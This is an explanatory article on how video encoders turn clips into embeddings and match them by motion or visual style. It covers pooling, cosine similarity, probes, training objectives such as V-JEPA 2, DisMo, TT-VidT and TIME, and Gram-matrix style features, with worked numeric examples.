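# How video models match clips by motion and visual style, and how far their matches can be explained

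## What it means for a video model to match two clips

A video encoder is a neural network that turns a clip, usually a few seconds of video, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Every clip's embedding has the same length, so software can compare two clips by comparing their embeddings, without going back to the pixels. Commercial products already do this. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page lists output sizes from 128 to 3,072 numbers, and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* announcement gives a limit of 120 seconds of video input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* product page quotes a customer whose staff search a video archive by submitting a clip instead of typing words.

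Two clips can be similar in different ways. A search using a clip of a dog walking through a park could return other walking animals, other dogs, other parks, or unrelated scenes with the same faded colours. The results depend on what information the encoder has put into the embedding and in what proportions.

### From frames to an embedding

Meta's video encoder V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), for example, first cuts each clip into patches two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across. Its successor, V-JEPA 2.1 (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), is trained mostly on clips of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. A clip of that size yields 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 patches, each with 1,536 raw colour values. A learned layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer layers, which add information from the other tokens to each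 one, taking account of their positions in space and time. A token that began as a patch of fur can end up carrying information about the animal around it and where that fur was a moment earlier.

That leaves 2,048 vectors where a search needs one. Pooling merges them, most simply by averaging. If $f_{t,p}$ is the vector for patch $p$ at time step $t$, with $T$ time steps and $P$ patches in each, the pooled embedding is

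$$e = \frac{1}{TP}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{p=1}^{P} f_{t,p}.$$

This is still common practice. *SurgCBVR* (2026), a benchmark for finding similar surgical videos, runs image encoders on sampled frames and video encoders on consecutive windows, then combines the results by averaging them or taking the largest value in each position.

Averaging loses information, mostly about motion. If the encoder handles each frame separately, the sum above does not depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of a door opening and the same clip played backwards get identical embeddings. A video encoder partly avoids this problem because its tokens exchange information across time before they are averaged. Even so, *SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the average mainly keeps what the clip looks like overall and discards how the features change.

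A model can also compare two clips without reducing each to a single vector. *Training-Free Composed Video Retrieval via Visual Representation-Guided Video-LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps one vector per frame, finds the closest frame in the other clip for each frame of the query, and averages those best scores. This preserves details that averaging the frame vectors would obscure. But the score doesn't depend on frame order, so shuffling the frames of either clip leaves it unchanged.

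### Cosine similarity and ranking

The usual score for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. If the software has already scaled every embedding to length 1, it can compute the similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

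To search a collection, the software embeds every item once and stores the results. It then embeds the query, computes its cosine with each stored vector and returns the few items with the highest scores, called the query's nearest neighbours. *Visual Search Augmented Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Attribute Value Extraction from Product Videos* (2026) uses this method for shop videos. It compares several key frames of a video with a database of product images, averages the cosines for each image and keeps the highest-scoring products. This kind of search always returns matches, even when nothing in the collection is much like the query.

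A clip's nearest neighbours can also show whether an encoder captures something it was meant to ignore. *CoSMo* (2026) presents an encoder for body motion and tests it on clips in which six characters all perform the same set of movements. The test takes a clip's five nearest neighbours, keeps those that show a *different* movement, and counts how often they show the same character as the query clip. Chance would give 17 per cent. The *CoSMo* encoder gives 22 to 25 per cent and the competing encoder 37 to 42, so embeddings meant to capture only movement still contain some information about the character's appearance.

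### Motion, style and content

Motion is the change from frame to frame, and it cannot be recovered from any single frame. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic and Pock (2022) built videos in which no single frame holds a useful clue to the action, but the movement of the original video appears when the frames play in sequence.

Appearance is everything a single frame shows, and it has two parts. Visual style is how a scene is rendered or filmed, including its colour, texture, lighting and framing, and whether it is a photograph or a pencil sketch. Semantic content is what the clip depicts and what a caption would mention, such as the dog, the park or the walk. Researchers often treat the two as one because every frame contains both. For instance, shuffling a clip's frames destroys the motion but leaves both style and content unchanged. If an encoder still matches the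 shuffled clip to the original, it relies on appearance, but the test doesn't show whether it relies on style or content.

Content and motion are also hard to separate cleanly. Captions name actions, and some actions can be identified without motion. Huberman and colleagues point out that a cello, a razor or a basketball court in a single frame is often enough to identify the action. Opening and closing a door can't be told apart this way, because a still of a half-open door fits both. A named action therefore counts as appearance only to the extent that a single frame reveals it.

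Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, make almost the same distinction in different terms. They call information from single frames "static" and information that needs several frames "dynamic", and they avoid "motion" because a fixed flashing light changes without moving. Under the broad definition above, the flashing light counts as motion. They also note that movement can reveal shape, since a camouflaged animal may be invisible in every still frame but show its outline when it moves.

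Three cases put more strain on the definitions.

- **Dancing.** Huberman and colleagues observe that a waltz and a breakdance are both "dancing" and have entirely different motion. They match in semantic content at the level of the label and not in motion. Two waltzes differ in execution too, yet most viewers would call their motion similar. So similarity of motion comes in degrees, which a set of action labels cannot express.
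- **Gait.** People speak of someone's style of walking. But a limp or a swagger lies in the timing of the steps, which a still does not show, and it stays the same if an artist redraws the clip in charcoal. That makes it motion. Huberman and colleagues treat it this way when they test whether encoders can tell four walking sequences apart across changes of visual style.
- **Camera movement.** A slow pan changes nearly every pixel from frame to frame, so it is motion, and it is also a choice about how to film, so it is style. Here the categories do overlap. It helps to say whether a match follows the movement of the camera or of the subject, because an encoder could pair a pan across a harbour with a pan across a car park although nothing in either scene moves.

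### A worked example with three axes

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first represents motion (+1 for walking, −1 for jumping), the second rendering (+1 for film, −1 for sketch) and the third the object (+1 for a dog, −1 for a cat). Training multiplies each number by a fixed weight. The query is a filmed clip of a walking dog, so all three numbers are positive.

With weights (1, 2, 1), the query becomes (1, 2, 1), and the same walking dog drawn as a sketch becomes (1, −2, 1). The sketch's dot product with the query is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, and each vector has squared length 6, so the cosine is −2/6, or −0.33. A filmed dog that jumps becomes (−1, 2, 1) and scores 4/6, or 0.67. This encoder therefore ranks the filmed jump far above the sketched walk, even though only the sketch matches the query's movement. If the larger weight is on motion instead, giving (2, 1, 1), the two scores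 swap.

| Clip compared with the query | Weights (1, 2, 1) | Weights (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking dog, sketch | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Jumping dog, film | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Walking cat, film | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The clips are the same in both columns. In this small model, the cosine is calculated by adding the squared weight of every axis on which two clips agree, subtracting the squared weight of every axis on which they disagree, and dividing the result by the sum of all the squared weights. Doubling a weight therefore quadruples the amount its axis adds or subtracts. With weights (1, 2, 1), rendering accounts for four sixths of the total weight and can outweigh motion and object combined.

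*ConViS-Bench* (Liberatori, Conti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score of much the same form for practical use. It rates the similarity of two videos separately on named concepts, such as the main action or the location, then adds the ratings using weights that sum to one. In the paper's example, two clips show people doing a side plank, one indoors and one on a beach. Viewers would call the clips alike if they cared about the exercise, but not if they cared about the place. The user of the score picks the weights and can read each rating, whereas in an ordinary embedding training has fixed the weights, the axes have no names, and the cosine gives only the total.

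Real encoders are messier than three independent switches, but the example shows why we can't say whether two clips are similar until something sets the weights.

### How training sets the weights

**Action labels.** The oldest common method trains a network to pick the right label for a clip from a list. The vector just before the final decision can then serve as the clip's embedding. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes the two datasets that appear most often in this field: Kinetics-400, with about 240,000 training clips in 400 classes, and Something-Something V2, with about 169,000 in 174 classes centred on motion. This training rewards the network for encoding whatever separates the labels, so if seeing a cello is enough to pick the right one, training does little to make the network encode the bowing.

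Caption training uses two encoders, one for images or video and one for text. It pulls a clip's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other clips' captions, a method called contrastive learning. *Perception Encoder* (2025) trains an image and video encoder this way and finds that its best general-purpose embeddings are in the middle layers of the network, not at the output. The embedding has to preserve what people write in captions, but they write little about movement, and Huberman and colleagues note that "a person walking" fits many different walks.

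VideoMAE learns by masked reconstruction and needs no labels or captions. Tong and colleagues hide about 90 per cent of a clip's patches and train an encoder and decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Neighbouring frames are so alike that the network could often copy a hidden patch from the frame before. The method therefore hides the same positions in every frame, a technique called tube masking. Because the network predicts pixels, the loss depends on colour and texture as well as movement.

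**Latent prediction.** V-JEPA 2 also hides patches, but it predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels. Assran and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

over the hidden patches. Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $\Delta$ marks the missing positions and $P$ is a second network that makes the prediction. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own, and "sg" means that no training signal passes through it. These two precautions are there because the network could otherwise bring the error to zero by giving every input the same vector. The hope is that the embedding will keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and drop what is not, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Huberman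 and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since a steady appearance is also highly predictable and may be the easier thing to learn.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine these methods in *Rethinking JEPA*. They first train an encoder to predict pixels, then freeze it and train a second encoder to predict the first one's embeddings.

DINO is a family of image encoders that learn from unlabelled pictures, roughly by giving different crops of the same picture matching embeddings. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, run the latest version on each video frame separately. It scores higher than V-JEPA 2 on Kinetics and lower on Something-Something V2, which fits their description of Kinetics as focused on appearance. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *Temporal vs. Spatial*, report a similar split on a small set of sports broadcasts, where DINOv3 did well on actions recognisable from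 a pose and worse on those that depend on movement. If a clip's DINO frame embeddings are simply averaged, any match must come from appearance.

### Optical flow and probes

Optical flow, at the opposite extreme from DINO, maps the direction and speed of each pixel's apparent movement from one frame to the next. Researchers often display it as colour, with hue for direction and saturation for speed, and some encoders take it as input alongside or instead of the ordinary frames. Flow loses the colour and look of the moving objects (*Dynamic Appearance*, 2022). It is still not ideal for matching by motion, because it records movement in the image, which can differ between two clips of what a person would call the same action. A walk towards the camera and a walk across the frame produce different maps, as do a horse and a child moving at the same pace, and a shaking camera adds movement everywhere.

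A probe is a small model used to find out what information an encoder's embeddings contain. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights and trains the probe on its outputs to predict something, such as the direction in which a ball rolls. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses linear probes on averaged patches. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so if it succeeds, the information was already there in a simple form. An attentive probe is more powerful because it learns how to combine the separate tokens, so a good result may be partly due to the probe. When Siméoni and colleagues classify actions with DINOv3, the encoder processes each frame separately, and a four-layer attentive probe then relates the frames to one another.

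A linear probe can identify motion perfectly from an encoder's output without showing whether motion affects which clips match. If the three-axis encoder has weights of (0.1, 2, 1), a probe that reads the sign of the first number always distinguishes walking from jumping. But that difference barely changes the cosine, and a filmed dog that jumps still scores 0.996 against the filmed dog that walks.

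## Training experiments: what makes a model encode motion

Training determines how much weight motion gets in an embedding, and researchers can study this by changing one part of the training and measuring the encoder again. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, most of them because they thought the usual objectives let a network score well while encoding little about how things move.

### Why ordinary objectives reward appearance

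Many action labels are easy to guess from a still. *TT-VidT* (Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving one frame of each clip to the image encoder DINOv3 and training an attentive probe on the output. On HMDB51, which has about 7,000 clips in 51 action classes, the probe named the action correctly 57.51% of the time. On Jester, a collection of short hand-gesture clips, it was right 62.37% of the time, even though movement defines the classes. Some of this accuracy may come from traces of motion in the still, such as a blurred hand. Either way, a network training on labels like these can get more than half of them right without comparing frames.

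Captions have a different weakness, which is that they contain little information about how things move. *The Time Machine* (Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara, 2026) adds that training on language may limit a network to the concepts people put in captions. Text has a similar limitation in video generation, where *What Moves?* (Fundel, Ben Alaya and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts as coarse and indirect control over how objects move. Text too coarse to specify a movement for a generator is probably also too coarse to teach that movement to an encoder.

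Reconstruction looks more promising, because a network that fills in missing pixels also has to place moving parts correctly. But colour and texture account for most of the difference between a predicted frame and the real one, and a misplaced limb affects only the pixels around it. In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a video generator with 4 billion parameters, trained to remove noise from real clips. They added noise at one of 100 levels to each of 35,000 training videos, then compared the model's loss on each clip with its loss on the same clip with the frames shuffled. At the noise levels for roughly the first 60 steps of generation, which settle the coarse motion, shuffling hardly changed the loss, so the model could ignore frame order with almost no increase in loss. When they trained it to predict optical flow along with the pixels, its loss became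 very sensitive to shuffling. This was a generator, not an encoder, and a network can learn things that barely reduce its loss, but the result shows how weakly pixel reconstruction encourages a model to learn motion.

Predicting embeddings instead of pixels removes some of this detail from the target. Skackauskas and colleagues argue that this training still rewards spatial accuracy directly and leaves temporal accuracy as a by-product. Huberman and colleagues raised a similar doubt about V-JEPA 2.

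One possible fix is to add motion to the training data. *SMILE* (2025) pastes a cut-out object onto each clip and moves it along a random path, so even a static clip contains motion. The network then fills in hidden patches as in VideoMAE, but it predicts features from CLIP, an image encoder trained on captions, instead of pixels. *SMILE* reports that on Something-Something V2, after fine-tuning on labels, the CLIP targets added 3.6 points and the moving objects about half a point. Researchers often use this dataset to test motion, yet the larger gain came from features of single images.

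The same work found a more encouraging result when it replaced all natural video with synthetic clips of objects moving over images of random noise. With CLIP targets, pretraining on these clips raised accuracy on Something-Something V2 to 64.1%, compared with 49.8% without any pretraining and 67.0% for VideoMAE trained on real clips. A network can thus learn a good deal from moving shapes alone. But fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so these scores are weak evidence of which clips the frozen embedding would match.

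### DisMo: supplying the appearance separately

*DisMo* (Ressler-Antal, Fundel and colleagues, 2025) keeps reconstruction as the objective but changes what the embedding has to contribute to it. It trains two networks together.

1. The motion extractor takes eight frames, sampled at six per second, so a clip lasts little more than a second. An image encoder processes each frame, a transformer then combines information across the frames, and the result is one motion embedding $m_t$ for each time step $t$.
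2. The frame generator receives a source frame $x_t$, the embedding $m_t$ and a time gap $\Delta$. Its task is to produce the later frame $x_{t+\Delta}$.
3. Between the two sits a bottleneck. The motion embedding is too small to hold a picture of the later frame. The source frame already supplies the objects, colours and setting, so the best use of the limited space is for whatever the source frame lacks, which is mostly how things are about to move.
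4. Random augmentations change the clip's colour, brightness and contrast, and also crop, rotate or shift it. Each change applies equally to all frames, because a change that varied from frame to frame would look like motion.

Without the augmentations, the extractor could help the generator by encoding some of the later frame's appearance in the embedding. Yeh and colleagues describe a version in which the extractor and the generator receive differently altered views of the clip, so details copied from one view are wrong for the other.

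The loss uses flow matching, a standard way of training image generators. It mixes the target frame with random noise $z_0$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the generator $v$ predicts the direction from the noise to the frame:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(z_\tau, x_t, m_t, \tau) - (x_{t+\Delta} - z_0)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad z_\tau = \tau\, x_{t+\Delta} + (1-\tau)\, z_0 .$$

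This formula compares frames with frames, as any reconstruction loss does, and has no term for motion. The embedding encodes motion only because the generator gets most other information from $x_t$.

To find out which parts matter, Ressler-Antal and colleagues estimated how much information DisMo's embedding holds about the action in a clip and divided that by the information it holds about the actor. Without a source frame or augmentations the ratio was 0.47, so the embedding held more information about the actor than the action. Adding the source frame raised it to 3.07, and the augmentations to 5.56. These estimates are rough. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, gets a ratio of 3.72 in the same paper, but in another of the paper's tests the actor is identified from V-JEPA's embeddings 96% of the time. With five actors and five actions, an embedding that identifies the actor so reliably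 can't have a true ratio much above 1. The ratios are probably more reliable for ranking DisMo's own variants than as measurements.

The main results come from a nearest-neighbour test, so they are directly relevant to matching. The test averages each clip's embeddings over time and labels the clip based on the labels of its nearest neighbours, without a trained classifier.

| Model | Jester (%) | Something-Something V2 (%) |
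|---|---|---|
| DisMo | 56.66 | 22.19 |
| VideoMAE v2 | 43.83 | 16.56 |
| V-JEPA | 30.84 | 21.11 |
| VideoMAE | 20.11 | 7.06 |

DisMo is well ahead on gestures, but on Something-Something V2 it leads V-JEPA by only about one point. It reached that score after 17 million training samples, compared with V-JEPA's 270 million. Both models were trained partly on unlabelled clips from Something-Something V2. Even DisMo's neighbours give the wrong label for more than three quarters of the clips in that dataset, so building in motion this way improves the matches but doesn't make them reliable.

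### TT-VidT: an anchor frame and eight motion tokens

Yeh and colleagues wanted to know what makes an encoder favour motion. Published models differ in size, data, architecture and objective at once, so comparing their scores can't isolate the cause. The team designed their own encoder, TT-VidT, and trained it and the encoders they compared it with on the same clips for the same number of steps.

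TT-VidT also reads eight frames at six per second. An image encoder initialized from DINOv3's weights turns each frame into 256 spatial tokens of 768 numbers. Each frame also gets eight motion tokens of the same length. Through twelve layers, the motion tokens first gather information from their own frame and then exchange it with earlier frames. In the TT1D version, only the motion tokens take part in this exchange, while TT3D also includes a coarse summary of each frame, made of 16 spatial tokens.

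The training objective, Diff Compression, uses the first frame as an anchor. A decoder $D$ reconstructs every later frame $x_t$ from the anchor's full set of spatial tokens $z_1$ and the eight motion tokens $m_t$ of the frame in question:

$$\hat{x}_t = D(z_1, m_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ell(\hat{x}_t, x_t).$$

Here $T$ is 8 and $\ell$ is a diffusion or flow-matching loss like the one in DisMo. The anchor supplies 256 × 768 = 196,608 numbers, and the motion tokens supply 8 × 768 = 6,144, or 1/32 as many. The motion tokens don't have to repeat anything the decoder can take from the first frame.

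This limits the appearance information in the motion tokens but doesn't eliminate it. If a hand first appears in the fourth frame, the anchor contains nothing about its colour or sleeve, so only the motion tokens can hold that information.

### The sweep of 24 combinations

Yeh and colleagues trained four encoders of roughly 170 to 190 million parameters with each of six objectives, on about 1.7 million clips. The encoders are TT1D, TT3D, one modelled on DisMo's, and a standard 3D transformer of the VideoMAE type, in which all patches of all frames exchange information. Three of the objectives are autoregressive, meaning the network predicts later frames from earlier ones. The scores below are accuracies on Jester, measured with an attentive probe on the frozen encoder.

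| Encoder | Masked reconstruction | Masked, with diffusion | Adaptive autoregressive | Two-jump autoregressive | Plain autoregressive | Diff Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3D transformer | 39.47 | 31.68 | 12.85 | 13.01 | 12.85 | 19.82 |
| DisMo-style | 29.71 | 21.66 | 16.46 | 15.94 | 13.54 | 12.98 |
| TT1D | 26.65 | 15.68 | 11.70 | 10.45 | 11.86 | 24.32 |
| TT3D | 11.07 | 10.32 | 12.85 | 10.42 | 11.83 | 53.89 |

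The best-scoring combination, the TT3D encoder trained with the Diff Compression objective, scores 53.89. The score falls to 11.07 when masked reconstruction replaces Diff Compression, and to 19.82 when the standard 3D transformer replaces TT3D. Because neither does well without the other, a researcher who tried Diff Compression only on a standard encoder, or TT3D only with a standard objective, would have had good reason to drop the idea.

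The sweep understates the DisMo-style row's performance because it uses no augmentations, which DisMo depends on. Adding them raises that row's score with the adaptive autoregressive objective from 16.46 to 46.95. With the same objective, they also raise the standard 3D transformer's score from 12.85 to 32.62.

The decoder also matters a lot, even though researchers discard it after training. In the sweep, the decoder had first learned to reconstruct single images. Yeh and colleagues then gave it better initial weights by training it for three passes over video clips, where it reconstructed a later frame from an earlier frame's spatial tokens and a one-vector summary of the later frame. This raised the winning pair's score from 53.89 to 73.25. A decoder with random initial weights gave 28.46 or 20.21, depending on its loss. The better initial weights barely helped the DisMo-style model, which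 went from 46.95 to 47.31, and Yeh and colleagues did not test this initialization with masked reconstruction.

Results got worse as the decoder got larger. With the video start, the small decoder gives 73.25, the medium one 69.99 and the large one 34.37. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a powerful decoder can do more of the reconstruction by itself, so the motion tokens need to encode less. This is consistent with how a bottleneck works, but they did not test it separately.

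One further control started the standard 3D transformer from the weights of the image encoder DINOv3, as far as they fit. Its Jester score moved only from 39.47 to 39.53, so the pretrained weights don't explain the full model's gain. Another control replaced the learned motion tokens with the difference between the later frame's features and the first frame's. It scored 64.7 on Jester and 24.8 on Something-Something V2, where the full model scores 25.92. Separating the first frame from what changes after it therefore seems to account for most of the gain, with learned tokens adding a smaller amount.

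With a single frame, DINOv3 scored 62.37 on Jester, higher than the best pair in the sweep and all the retrained rivals. Only TT3D variants with the video-trained decoder beat it. DINOv3 comes from a much larger training run, so the comparison isn't purely about motion, but a Jester score of 40 or 50 doesn't prove that a model recognizes gestures from movement. Yeh and colleagues also ran a motion-inversion probe, which tests this more directly by mirroring or reversing clips.

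The readout also matters for matching, because a cosine search can't reweight the embedding as a probe can. When Yeh and colleagues labelled Jester clips by their 20 nearest neighbours in cosine similarity, TT-VidT's accuracy was 27.05%, against 73.25% with the probe, so motion is far easier to extract from its embedding with a probe than to find in its raw matches. TT-VidT still did better on the nearest-neighbour test than the retrained VideoMAE (14.30%) and DisMo (12.27%).

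### How much of the actor remains

Ressler-Antal and colleagues describe DisMo's representation as independent of appearance, object identity and pose. Their main test uses the Invariant Action Recognition Dataset, in which five people perform five actions in front of several cameras. They collected embeddings of the actors eating, running, walking and jumping, then used the 20 nearest neighbours of each drinking clip to guess which of the same actors it showed. The guess was right 23.82% of the time with DisMo, 96.23% with V-JEPA and 99.14% with VideoMAE, compared with 20% for random guessing.

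Yeh and colleagues ran an identity test on the same dataset with their retrained models and got a very different figure for DisMo.

| Model, as retrained | Actor identified (%) |
|---|---|
| DisMo, with augmentations | 99.56 |
| VideoMAE | 98.90 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 98.79 |
| TT-VidT | 70.99 |
| Single frame, DINOv3 | 100.00 |
| Chance | 20.00 |

The two tests differ in several ways, so this result may not refute the claim of independence. The most important difference is how they divide the clips. Yeh and colleagues split them at random, so a clip of one actor walking can have that actor's other walks among its possible neighbours. Clothing, position in the frame or a habitual way of walking could then identify the actor. In the original test, which held out drinking, a neighbour has to resemble the query even though the two show different actions. The random split makes the actor easier to identify,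 but it is also closer to an ordinary search, where the collection may contain another clip of the same person doing the same thing.

The retrained DisMo also differs from the original in its training data, frame generator and augmentations. It was trained on about 1.7 million clips, compared with the original's 2.8 million, and none came from Kinetics or Something-Something V2. The original's frame generator was a pretrained network of 675 million parameters, while the retrained model used a much smaller decoder. Yeh and colleagues describe their augmentations as spatial, while the original's also altered colour and brightness. These differences reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy on Jester gesture clips from 56.66% to 12.27%, so the retrained model is weak evidence about what else the original encodes.

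The retraining shows that DisMo's general recipe of a source frame, a bottleneck and augmentations doesn't guarantee an embedding free of identity, since it improved motion scores but left the actor almost perfectly recognisable. It doesn't show that the released model leaks identity to the same degree. Testing the original weights on the random split, or the retrained weights on the held-out action, would settle most of the disagreement.

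TT-VidT's 70.99% is well below the rest but still three and a half times chance, so its eight tokens carry much information about the actor. Some of that information may be motion. The definitions used here count a person's gait as motion, so a pure motion encoder might well match two clips of the same actor walking. The test can't separate information about gait from information about appearance, such as clothing.

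Research on animating people also suggests that a bottleneck helps a model encode motion, though some models seem to need an additional loss term that penalises appearance directly. *Compact Motion Embeddings for Feed-forward Unified Human Animation* (2026) transfers the movement of one person, the driver, to a picture of another. In its experiments, appearance leaked through the motion embedding when training lacked a contrastive loss, and there was an optimal number of motion tokens. With the full training, interpolating between two drivers' embeddings changed the pose and expression smoothly while the face stayed that of the person in the picture.

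### What the small scale leaves open

Yeh and colleagues ran most of the 24 combinations once, but repeated three of them with three training seeds and three probe seeds each. On Jester, the worst of the nine TT-VidT measurements was 67.78, while the best for the standard transformer with masked reconstruction was 43.25. The gap was still more than 31 points after training for 15 epochs instead of 8. Chance variation therefore doesn't explain TT-VidT's lead, although it may explain small differences between combinations that were run only once.

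Scale is the more serious limit. The retrained V-JEPA 2, which was not part of the sweep, has 171 million parameters and learned from the same 1.7 million clips. The native version, which Skackauskas and colleagues tested, has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 22 million samples, with more than a million hours of video. With a linear probe on averaged features, the retrained V-JEPA 2 scores 9.82% on Something-Something V2, TT-VidT 14.44% and the native V-JEPA 2 49.78%. The two papers' procedures differ in detail, and the native model had seen that dataset's clips in training. Even so, the gap is so wide that the retrained model's low scores can't be used to judge latent prediction in general. They show only that it learns little about motion at this scale.

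More data might not help TT-VidT in the same way. When Yeh and colleagues added Kinetics clips to the training mixture and trained for six epochs instead of eight, its Jester score fell from 73.25 to 44.13. Its accuracy on the five-actor dataset, where they think appearance helps, rose from 74.84 to 79.89. They don't identify the cause, but the change suggests that a design can favour motion when trained on one collection of clips and do so much less when trained on another.

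### Camera movement, and motion in one region

A clip can contain both object and camera movement, and a motion encoder has to handle them together. Ressler-Antal and colleagues tested how DisMo does this, starting with videos from a fixed camera, in which only objects move. They made one version with simulated camera movement added and another with only the camera movement, then compared DisMo's embeddings of all three. The embedding of the combined clip shared information with both of the others. As they strengthened the camera movement, the information shared with the camera-only clip rose from 1.37 to 4.40 nats (a unit of information), while that shared with the object-only clip fell from 3.59 to 1.57. A search with a fast pan would therefore probably return other pans, whatever the subject was doing.

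Fundel and colleagues use an encoder that processes the whole video and produces a separate motion embedding for each region the user marks. They point out that cropping the clip to the subject would remove the background needed to interpret the movement. A person walking away from the camera and a camera zooming out can look the same inside the crop. During training, a decoder receives the current frame, a description of the region's appearance and the motion embedding, and predicts where points in the region will go next. This extends DisMo's idea, since the decoder gets the appearance separately and now predicts only positions, not colour or texture.

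### TIME: point tracks and nothing else

Skackauskas and colleagues go furthest and remove the pixels from the encoder's input as well. Their model, TIME, sees only point tracks, the paths of 1,024 points from a regular grid as they move through 24 frames. For a point $i$ at time $t$ the input is

$$s_i(t) = [\,\Delta_{\text{local}},\ \Delta_{\text{global}},\ \Delta_{\text{dev}},\ o\,],$$

where $\Delta_{\text{local}}$ is the point's movement to the next frame, $\Delta_{\text{global}}$ its movement since the first frame, $\Delta_{\text{dev}}$ a measure of how it differs from its 16 nearest neighbours, and $o$ marks whether something hides it. Training hides 75% of the tracks and asks the network to reconstruct their local and global movements. More than 80% of the points in the training data are static, so a network could do well by predicting that nothing moves. The loss therefore counts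 each moving point seven times as much as a static one.

TIME was trained only on simulated video: 250,000 clips, about 140 hours, in which rigid objects such as cubes and teapots collide while the camera stays fixed. When TIME is applied to real video, a separate program first extracts the tracks.

The main test uses a linear classifier to tell apart the actions in 14 opposite pairs from Something-Something V2, such as opening and closing or folding and unfolding. Its accuracy averages 88.53% with TIME, 89.36% with V-JEPA 2 and 71.87% with VideoMAE v2. For actions that differ only in direction, training on 140 hours of colliding shapes thus gives nearly the same accuracy as training on more than a million hours of real video. The native V-JEPA 2 also clearly encodes direction, even though its training objective doesn't explicitly target motion.

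Motion alone is often not enough to identify an action. On all 174 classes of Something-Something V2, TIME alone gets 19.42% with a linear probe, less than the 21.95% that DINOv3 gets from four frames. The tracks show that something moves into something else, but often not what either thing is. Concatenating the TIME and DINOv3 embeddings gives 34.60%. Adding TIME to V-JEPA 2 gains 0.22 points on this dataset, but 10.75 points on Ego-Exo4D, a collection of skilled activities such as cooking and bicycle repair. So V-JEPA 2 already encodes most of the motion information that TIME provides for short, simple actions, but lacks some of it for finer ones.

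Colour and texture can affect whether two clips match in TIME's embedding only through tracking errors, which is a stronger guarantee than any bottleneck gives. The tracks still carry some information that a single frame would show, because points that move together can outline an object's shape and the tracks depend on the camera's position. The tracker also makes mistakes on fast or blurred movement, and a grid of points laid over the first frame misses objects that enter later.

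Keeping motion in its own embedding also allows a search to set its weight openly. Scale the motion and appearance embeddings to length 1, multiply them by $\sqrt{w}$ and $\sqrt{1-w}$, and join them. The cosine between two clips is then

$$w\cos(\text{motion}) + (1-w)\cos(\text{appearance}).$$

The user can read each term separately, as with the ConViS-Bench score. Skackauskas and colleagues tested joined embeddings with classifiers but not with nearest neighbours, so it is not yet known how good such matches would be.

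## Encoders trained to match visual style

The appearance half of a joined embedding still mixes style with content. If it comes from an encoder like DINOv3, two clips can score highly because both look like faded film stock or because both show a harbour. Most attempts to match by style alone began with still images, and researchers now score style in video largely by applying image scores frame by frame.

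### Gram matrices

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new patches of a texture from a single example. They used VGG-19, a network trained to name objects in photographs. Each layer of VGG-19 has many channels, and each channel is a map of how strongly one feature, such as a diagonal edge, appears at each position in the image. If $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

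$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

An entry is large when features $i$ and $j$ are strong in the same places. The sum runs over every position, so the matrix doesn't record where those places are.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for stripes and one for orange, and an image has four positions.

| Image | Stripes | Orange | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12}$ | $G_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange stripes on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
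| Orange stripes, moved around | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grey stripes on the left, plain orange on the right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging each channel gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three images, so they are identical after average pooling. The Gram matrix doesn't change with the rearrangement in the second row, but it changes in the third row, where the stripes are no longer orange. The cosine between the full matrices of the first and third images, each written as a list of four numbers, is 0.71.

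To generate a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices at several layers matched those of the example. When they used an ordinary photograph as the example, the result kept the structure of small regions but scrambled their overall arrangement. For moving textures such as smoke or a flag, *Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-range Spatial and Temporal Correlations* (2021) also correlates each position with its neighbours, which restores some of the lost layout.

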